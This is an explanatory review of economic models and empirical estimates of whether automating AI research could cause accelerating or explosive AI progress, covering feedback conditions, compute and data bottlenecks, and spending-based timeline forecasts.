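| Acemoglu | AI takes over a few existing tasks within ten years, with no effect on research | Under 0.1 points of extra growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | A similar calculation with different data | 0.7 points of extra growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation of production and research at its historical pace | Growth of 2.5 percent by 2075 |
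| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Automation at the pace of the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Trammell and Korinek | Full automation of production, at no stated date | Much faster growth, usually accelerating |

Several of these results are compatible. Acemoglu could be right about the next ten years, and Trammell and Korinek about what happens after full automation. The two cases from Jones and Tonetti have the same weak links, so the difference between them comes from the speed of automation, not the elasticity.

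Other economists doubt that weak links would delay an explosion for so long. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can diverge despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The blogger Bayesian Investor notes in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even Jones and Tonetti's fast case has growth of only 13 percent in 2040, and predicts at least 30 percent because he expects automation to come sooner. At 13 percent an economy doubles in just under six years, and at 30 percent in less than three. Growth theory can't determine whose timing is right, because that depends on how soon AI and robots can do the last essential tasks for less than people charge.

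## Would automating AI research make AI progress accelerate?

AI research could speed up long before the rest of the economy, because AI companies can use each model to help build the next one. Progress is already fast, but the companies also add researchers and chips every year, so its speed alone is weak evidence that AI is doing much to speed up its own development. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without more people or computing power.

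### The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

Their condition extends Jones's equation, in which technology grows at the rate R^λ / A^β. Here A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, which combines people, AI systems and the computing power for experiments. Suppose A rises by 1 percent. This has two effects on the growth rate:

1. The growth rate falls by β percent, because the next improvement is harder to find.
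2. Better algorithms also make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. If research effort rises by e percent, the growth rate rises by λ · e percent.

Progress speeds up if λ · e is larger than β, which is the same as (λ/β) · e > 1. Cunningham and colleagues split e into two steps, from algorithms to capabilities and from capabilities to research effort. The condition then becomes

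return to research × research boost × capability gain > 1

The return to research is λ/β, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The research boost is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The capability gain is the number of ECI points gained by multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e (about 2.7).

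The size of an ECI point doesn't affect the answer. If Epoch doubled the number of points between every pair of models, the capability gain in points would double, the boost from each point would halve, and their product would stay the same.

The condition doesn't mention full automation, so progress could start to accelerate by itself while people were still doing some of the work.

### A first estimate

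When technology grows at a steady rate, the return to research, λ/β, equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and that research effort has too, because staff and chips both grew at about that pace. These assumptions give a return to research of 1.

They put the capability gain at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. This assumes that better algorithms and more compute improve a model in the same way. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. The remaining quantity is the research boost, x:

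1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed about 0.15

Each ECI point would have to add at least 15 percent to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15 percent more productive.

Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, and the product is roughly 0.56.

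At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48 percent. With a return to research of 1, it would have to raise effort by 100 percent to keep up the pace, so progress would slow down without more people or chips.

### How much the answer could change

This estimate is fragile. Recalculating the product with other plausible values can put it on either side of one:

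| Change to the calculation | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research inputs | 0.19 |
| The fourfold gain came entirely from the latest 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Tenfold growth in efficiency, with a tenth of research spending going to an input that grows 100-fold a year | 0.89 |

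Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and surveys and trials elsewhere have found smaller gains. The figure comes from the system card for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 16-point gap. Research effort also grows by less than human productivity, because research needs computing power too. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training leading models.

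The product could also be higher. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the boost from each point has been rising. If most of the gain came recently, the condition might already hold for the newest models. The product depends just as much on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, for which the calibration uses the threefold estimate for the main phase of training. Using the tenfold estimate for the whole process would raise the product.

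As the last row shows, the return to research would be lower if research effort also grew faster than the calibration assumes, so the faster estimate doesn't settle the question. One rapidly growing input is inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less, but the report doesn't show whether it ended at 5 percent or 50 percent.

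That share would offer another way to estimate the research boost. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the boost equals that percentage times the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would then require a share of at least half. If the share were a tenth, the boost would be only 1.5 to 3 percent per point.

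Anthropic released a different measure in September 2026. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Favaro and Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. By their measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the company published only totals, without the list of tasks or their individual ratings.

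The increase supports the view that the feedback is getting stronger, but it can't replace the 9 percent in the calculation, because Claude might lead a task that still takes as long as before or one that never held up the research. A company could measure the research boost more directly by giving similar teams models of different capability and comparing the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial of this kind, along with yearly figures for spending on inference compute and the training compute of models released since 2024. They also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

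In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Given the uncertainty, that position is better supported than any particular value of the product.

### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Progress in algorithms could accelerate without all of AI's capabilities improving faster. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect these to improve first, along with other skills whose results a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. The broad capabilities that raise economic output might improve much more slowly, perhaps because AI companies lack the data to train them.

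Progress in algorithms and progress in broad capabilities could diverge. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the flow of further improvements by 1.2 percent, so progress in algorithms accelerates. Suppose the same improvement also weakens the link between algorithms and broad capabilities by 0.5 percent. Broad capabilities would accelerate only if 1.2 minus 0.5 were greater than one, and it is only 0.7. AI could therefore solve old problems in mathematics at an increasing rate while its performance in ordinary jobs improved more and more slowly. The gap could also close, for example if narrow research systems discovered a method that let models learn from very few examples.

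Even within AI research, acceleration can be temporary. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent. A further hundredfold improvement cuts it by only another 5 percentage points, because the other process still uses as much as before. Progress would look explosive at first and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process too.

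A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. If a program uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, even a perfect version can only double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with designing new kinds of model, where a test can require an expensive training run. Rapid progress on the easier work could raise the product above one for a while without starting a long acceleration.

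### What if AI did all the software research?

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers complete automation, where AI systems can do everything human AI researchers do, with a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, so whether software progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. Progress speeds up if that return is above one and slows down if it is below one.

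Eth and Davidson put the return between 1 and 4, which suggests that full automation would probably be enough. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a wider range. Tadepalli collected these and other estimates. The last column below adds how long each doubling of efficiency would take compared with the one before, if twice the research effort doubled the pace of research:

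| Basis of the estimate | Return to research | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, low end | 0.4 | 2.8 times as long |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 15 percent longer |
| Davidson and Houlden, central value | 1.2 | 11 percent shorter |
| Language models | 1.9 | 28 percent shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden, high end | 3.6 | 39 percent shorter |

With a return of 1.2, an explosion would build gradually. If the first doubling took a month, the tenth would still take about 11 days. In the equation, the singularity comes about nine months after the start, though software would reach some limit before then. Davidson and Houlden allowed for such limits and thought it about 60 percent likely that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would compress more than ten years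 into that time.

Those probabilities apply only once AI has automated the research, so they aren't forecasts of what will happen by a particular date. They are also the authors' judgments. The central return of 1.2 comes from the history of computer vision, and nobody knows how well it describes research on today's language models.

### More capable AI or cheaper AI?

In these calculations, enough cheap AI researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

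He therefore divides AI research into tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, as in the growth models with weak links. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does with each unit of computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. With a fixed number of chips and people, progress accelerates only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

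If only efficiency improves, AI produces more on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can support. Improving capability without efficiency lets AI do more tasks, but it spreads the same chips across them and adds no AI labour.

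He estimates a return for each, and both must exceed one:

- **Efficiency.** The computing power needed for a given task fell about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Comparing the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07.
- **Capability.** METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After adjusting for how poorly the tasks substitute for one another, the return is 3.45.

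Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of them. He stresses that the inputs are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result about efficiency is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the sets. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of sets with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

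The capability estimate may be too optimistic. The 60 percent figure comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI, and real research may include a larger share of long projects. The lowest value in Tadepalli's range would reduce the figure to about 30 percent. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration. But the model could understate the effect of an AI with better research judgment than any person, because it counts such an AI only as an efficiency gain.

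Tadepalli's efficiency return is 1.07, while Cunningham and colleagues calculated 0.56, even though their underlying estimates of the return to research are almost the same. The results differ mainly because they apply to different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would accelerate with the help AI gives today, while Tadepalli asks where progress would lead if AI kept taking over tasks at its recent pace. At that pace, AI would eventually do nearly all the research, and the human share would hardly matter.

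Tadepalli also concludes that a government could prevent an explosion in his model by limiting efficiency gains, since the efficiency return would have to fall by only about 6 percent to reach one. But this return is also the quantity for which existing estimates vary most, differing by a factor of about ten, so a regulator would find it hard to enforce such a narrow limit on something it couldn't measure.

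### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

Software progress could also accelerate with help from the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), an NBER working paper. Their model economy has several research sectors, including AI software. Technological feedback occurs when progress in one sector makes research in another more productive. Economic feedback occurs when better technology raises output, which pays for more machines and more research.

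Software and chips can support each other's progress. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either technology raises the flow of new improvements by 0.6 percent in its own sector and 0.5 percent in the other. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.6 is less than one. But if both technologies improve by 1 percent, the flow rises by 1.1 percent in each sector, which is enough for both to accelerate.

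In general, progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of a table of all these effects exceeds one. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the effects grow with each trip around the network, once the mix of improvements has stabilized. In the example it is 1.1. It would fall to 0.6 if better chips helped software but better software did nothing for chips, because neither would then benefit from its own effect on the other.

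In one of the paper's simulations, AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. If the return to software research is close to one, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, full automation puts software almost exactly at the threshold, so even a small contribution from other sectors could push the whole system over it.

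This result doesn't contradict the estimate of 0.56, which comes from a paper that Halperin also co-wrote. Cunningham and colleagues measured feedback while people still do much of the research, whereas Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all the software research. The estimate of 0.56 also leaves out economic feedback, though Cunningham and colleagues use the eigenvalue condition when they add output to their model. AI research could therefore be below the threshold in 2026 and still accelerate rapidly after automation. The six years in the simulation begin only when AI can do all software research, and the papers don't establish when that will be.

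Economic feedback could also matter before full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' extended model, the contributions from research and from the economy add up, so with a research product of 0.56, higher spending would have to contribute another 0.44 to reach a total of 1. It would do so if each ECI point let a company spend 7 percent more on training compute. An effect of this size is possible, since AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But revenue can also grow because more customers adopt existing models, and investors fund most of today's spending based on their expectations. Economic feedback is also slower, because new chips and data centres take longer to build than new software.

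### How long does each round of improvement take?

Most of these models leave out the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. He shows that capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

In Solomonoff's 1985 model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total time approaches four years. At that point, the computers' speed becomes infinite in the model.

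If no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take just under four years, but every later one takes a month. The speed then grows about 4,000-fold a year but never becomes infinite. Making each round more productive wouldn't make it infinite either, because a company would still complete only 12 rounds a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of improvement are quick, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, but repeating only those would soon exhaust the possible gains. He expects growth to speed up as machines replace people and rounds become shorter, then continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off. Growth could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because training data lack important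 information.

Ord's argument weakens the case for a literal singularity more than the case for concern. Finite growth of 4,000-fold a year would still leave almost no time for testing or regulation. His argument also makes a few months of data hard to interpret. If some measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, then under the economic models this would suggest that the measure was heading towards infinity. Ord points out that growth rates could keep rising by 10 percentage points a month forever without the measure ever becoming infinite.

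The choice of measure can also mislead. An AI system's time horizon could become infinite once it stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's tests, even if it still learned slowly or lacked originality. The models by Davidson and his co-authors count how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, so Ord calls what they predict a labour explosion. He regards this prediction as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that would speed up research more than running more researchers.

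Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and the later phase in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling while research output kept rising, progress could still accelerate for a while, but only if each new model contributed more than the last.

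## Could compute, data or experiments hold back automated research?

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas, but the simplest models of a software intelligence explosion include only the researchers' work. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while the chips for experiments stayed fixed, would research keep speeding up?

That depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If it is above one, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments better. If it is below one, the chips eventually limit progress, however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would require in each case, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers:

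| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above one | The return to research exceeds 1 |
| Exactly one | The return to research, multiplied by labour's share of research inputs, exceeds 1 |
| Below one | Ideas get easier to find as technology advances |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because it would mean human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI. The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put labour's share at about a third, based mainly on OpenAI's 2024 budget. At that share, Davidson and Houlden's central return of 1.2 would count as 0.4.

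### What company spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably easy to substitute for each other.

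The first version of the model has two inputs, labour and computing power. Each 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.6.

The second version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity is slightly negative, which is impossible in the model, but the main estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without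 more experiments.

| Data | Elasticity, computing power as the input | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The data can't show which version is right. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it always equalled a third of training compute. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcounts moved with relative pay. The first estimate is fragile too, because it falls below one if computing is priced differently. No company in the sample had an increase in researchers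 nearly as large and sudden as automation would bring.

### How soon would the chips run out?

An elasticity below one would still allow a large acceleration. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, discusses an example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* With ρ at −0.2 (an elasticity of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take about 12 days.

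Better algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many test models of a given quality. Both inputs then grow at the same rate, so an explosion again requires only a return to research above one, whatever the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu's second version rules this out because it assumes that useful experiments must keep pace with the best models, which benefit from the same algorithms.

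The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments predict what will happen in large models. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But that would be a one-time gain, and research would keep accelerating only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models.

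Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test this directly. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would fully settle the question, partly because a convincing test might need a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

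A smaller test suggests that good judgment can replace some computing power. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research tasks, with 40 hours of computing on a single chip for each attempt. A separate AI system wrote all the code, so the test measured how well each participant chose experiments and interpreted the results. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert to reach the same score. However, the tasks were small and gave quick, clear feedback. On four of them, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, used computing time slightly more efficiently than the experts. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the model, it was only about half as efficient as the experts, though the experts had been able to see their scores.

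Records of automated research show why judgment matters more than quick thinking. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for automating the later stages of model training. Its agents spent 87 percent of their time waiting for computing jobs and 3.6 percent reasoning. If everything but the waiting had been instant, they would have finished only 13 percent sooner. They could have saved more time by choosing fewer or shorter jobs.

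More computing power doesn't help an agent that chooses badly. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each trained a model, and those that used more computing power did not produce models that people rated more highly. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 chip-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000.

### Research that must happen in sequence

Even with unlimited chips, researchers couldn't do everything at once. Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, through the parameter λ, but sets no limit on how fast progress can go. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster, so a year of advances would take less than nine hours. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers such extrapolation implausible because training runs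 and experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and because researchers must coordinate their plans and learn from one another's results.

Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, the ability to divide research among many workers and combine what they find. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example. Whichever is scarcer, this ability or the supply of researchers, limits progress. There are three possible outcomes:

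- If the ability to divide work grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual models hold.
- If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later.
- If it grows just fast enough to support steady progress, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate forever.

Copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share every result, so replacing human researchers with them could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Nobody has estimated how quickly coordination would improve after that. Trammell suggests giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, to see when extra agents start to duplicate work.

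### Gains that appear only in large models

A company with a fixed stock of chips might also miss improvements that work best in larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold efficiency gain at that size.

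Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated that it would reach about 350-fold at 2023 training budgets. Dividing computing power better between model size and training data added another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 percent of the gains the researchers could explain.

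If they are right, some of the progress that economists attribute to research came from larger training runs, and the return to research on a fixed stock of chips would be lower than historical data suggest. But the largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation.

There is also evidence of rapid progress at a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, contestants cut the training time 33-fold between 2024 and 2026, according to METR (2026). Some of that gain came from fitting the software to the hardware, which may not help with other models.

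### Taking the easy improvements first

AI agents may make fast progress at first and then run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. The share of improvements still undiscovered is

h · e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−b·y)

where h is the share within the agent's reach, x is spending on the agent and y is spending on people. The rates a and b measure how quickly each finds improvements. Suppose that the agent can reach 40 percent of the improvements and finds those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. With spending in thousands of dollars, a = 1 and b = 0.1:

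| Budget | Improvements found by the agent alone | Improvements found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

Spending a second $5,000 on the agent adds almost nothing, so running it for twice as long isn't like hiring a second person. The best plan is to spend about $1,800 on the agent and the rest of the budget on people. A more capable agent would make another burst of progress and reach a higher level before stalling. Progress would sustain itself only if each burst improved the next agent enough to produce a larger burst.

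METR measures this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. In the example, it is about $5,000. To estimate the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

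The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human work over the whole contest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 percent faster, while two older models found nothing that held up when METR checked it. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

These dollar figures depend on an uncertain estimate of what human work costs. If a 1 percent improvement cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The agents spent most of their money on experiments, while the two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. One of them told METR that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck.

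Newer models look much stronger on fresh problems. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since Opus 5.5 also did better than the experts, its expenditure horizon on those tasks was probably above $9,000. But nobody had worked on the tasks before, so plenty of easy improvements remained. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the test can't show whether people would find deeper ideas.

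### Data as an input

Better training data can improve a model without more chips or a new design, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency often include this gain. If most measured progress came from data, an AI company might not be able to repeat that progress just by adding researchers. Some data, such as how patients respond to a drug, has to come from the outside world, so a shortage of data would probably hold back broad capabilities more than the narrow ones used in AI research.

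The claim that data explains most progress has little support so far. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data selection at no more than threefold, a small part of the total they were trying to explain. They considered even that figure highly uncertain. It also excludes the data companies now create for the later stages of training. Ho and Whitfill say that evidence of a larger role for data could make an explosion less likely. They add that AI systems can filter data, verify answers and devise new practice problems, so improvements in data could become part of the feedback loop. They want experiments that vary data and algorithms separately.

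### Which limits have the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest that agents run out of easy improvements, because METR observed this directly on a problem that people were still improving. This limit may also be the most temporary, since each new model can find improvements that earlier ones missed. The next strongest evidence is that algorithmic gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in controlled experiments, but on models far smaller than those that matter for takeoff.

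A shortage of computing power for experiments ranks third because estimates of its effect contradict each other. It could still be the most important limit, especially if companies can't finance enough new chips. The case for limits on parallel research is persuasive, but no estimate supports it. The evidence that data will hold back automated AI research is weaker still.

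## What do compute spending and interest rates say about timelines?

Many timeline forecasts extrapolate the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Cotra, in her biological anchors report, and Davidson, in his takeoff model, both assumed that compute would keep growing for years. Better chips account for only part of that growth. The rest comes from higher spending, so anyone who extends the trend to 2035 also assumes that spending will keep rising.

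### How long can spending outgrow the economy?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*), 77 percent more than in 2025. The planned spending equals about 2.4 percent of the US economy's annual output of roughly $30 trillion, although some of the data centres are abroad.

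Suppose the economy grows by 5 percent a year in dollar terms, including inflation. The time the companies have left depends on how fast their spending grows:

| Yearly growth in spending | Time to reach 10% of US GDP | Time to equal all of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | under 3 years | about 7 years |
| 40% | about 5 years | about 13 years |
| 20% | about 11 years | about 28 years |

No country can put its whole output into data centres, so spending can't grow by 77 percent a year until 2033 unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Even 10 percent of GDP would be extraordinary, since US business investment in computer equipment and software has peaked at around 4 percent. World output is nearly four times that of the United States, so raising money from the whole world would allow less than three extra years of growth at 77 percent.

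Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. If a dollar bought 40 percent more computing each year and spending rose by 5 percent, compute would grow by 47 percent a year. A tenfold increase in training compute, which now takes about 18 months, would take six years.

Cunningham and colleagues name electric power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future compute. Higher prices are a smaller obstacle that already exists. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Some of the extra spending therefore buys the same parts at a higher price. They also found that AI companies' revenues had grown extremely fast, but that AI's effect on national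 productivity still appeared small. So far, AI has not noticeably enlarged the economy that has to finance its developers.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

How much later would AI milestones arrive if compute grew more slowly? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this for METR's time horizon. Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to Jones's equation, with experimental compute in the place of researchers. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

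growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent, and λ/β is the return to research. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use a return to research of about 0.95. One percent more compute then lengthens the horizon by about 0.9 percent, roughly half of it through larger training runs and half through the better algorithms that extra experiments produce.

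Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress in two ways. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, which halves its growth rate, the horizon would double only every 14 months.

For a realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own spending projections, which the press had reported in September 2025. In these, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The model then gives these delays, compared with extending the old trend:

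| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Tasks of one week, 50 percent success | 2 years |
| Tasks of one month, 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Tasks of one month, 80 percent success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028.

To check their model, Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Language models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Time horizons rose with compute about as steadily as the forecasting model requires, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest language models. If that shrinkage is real, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changed the result less. With staff numbers still growing,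 halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The model assumes that extra researchers, human or artificial, can't make up for missing compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), instead predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, but that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also predicted that AI would automate much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up progress.

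The dates also became outdated quickly. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR can reliably measure with its tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings longer. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in early 2028, around the time OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The forecast of 2033 no longer follows from the model, though the argument still applies to longer tasks and higher success rates.

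### When AI pays for its own growth

Epoch AI built *GATE* to include the possibility that better AI will enlarge the economy and so fund more compute, which a fixed spending forecast leaves out. Much as in Davidson's takeoff model, investment raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

The loop slows down because building capacity faster costs more and chips have physical limits. Users can slow it further by adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land. They can also assume either that all workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks, or that none of them ever works again.

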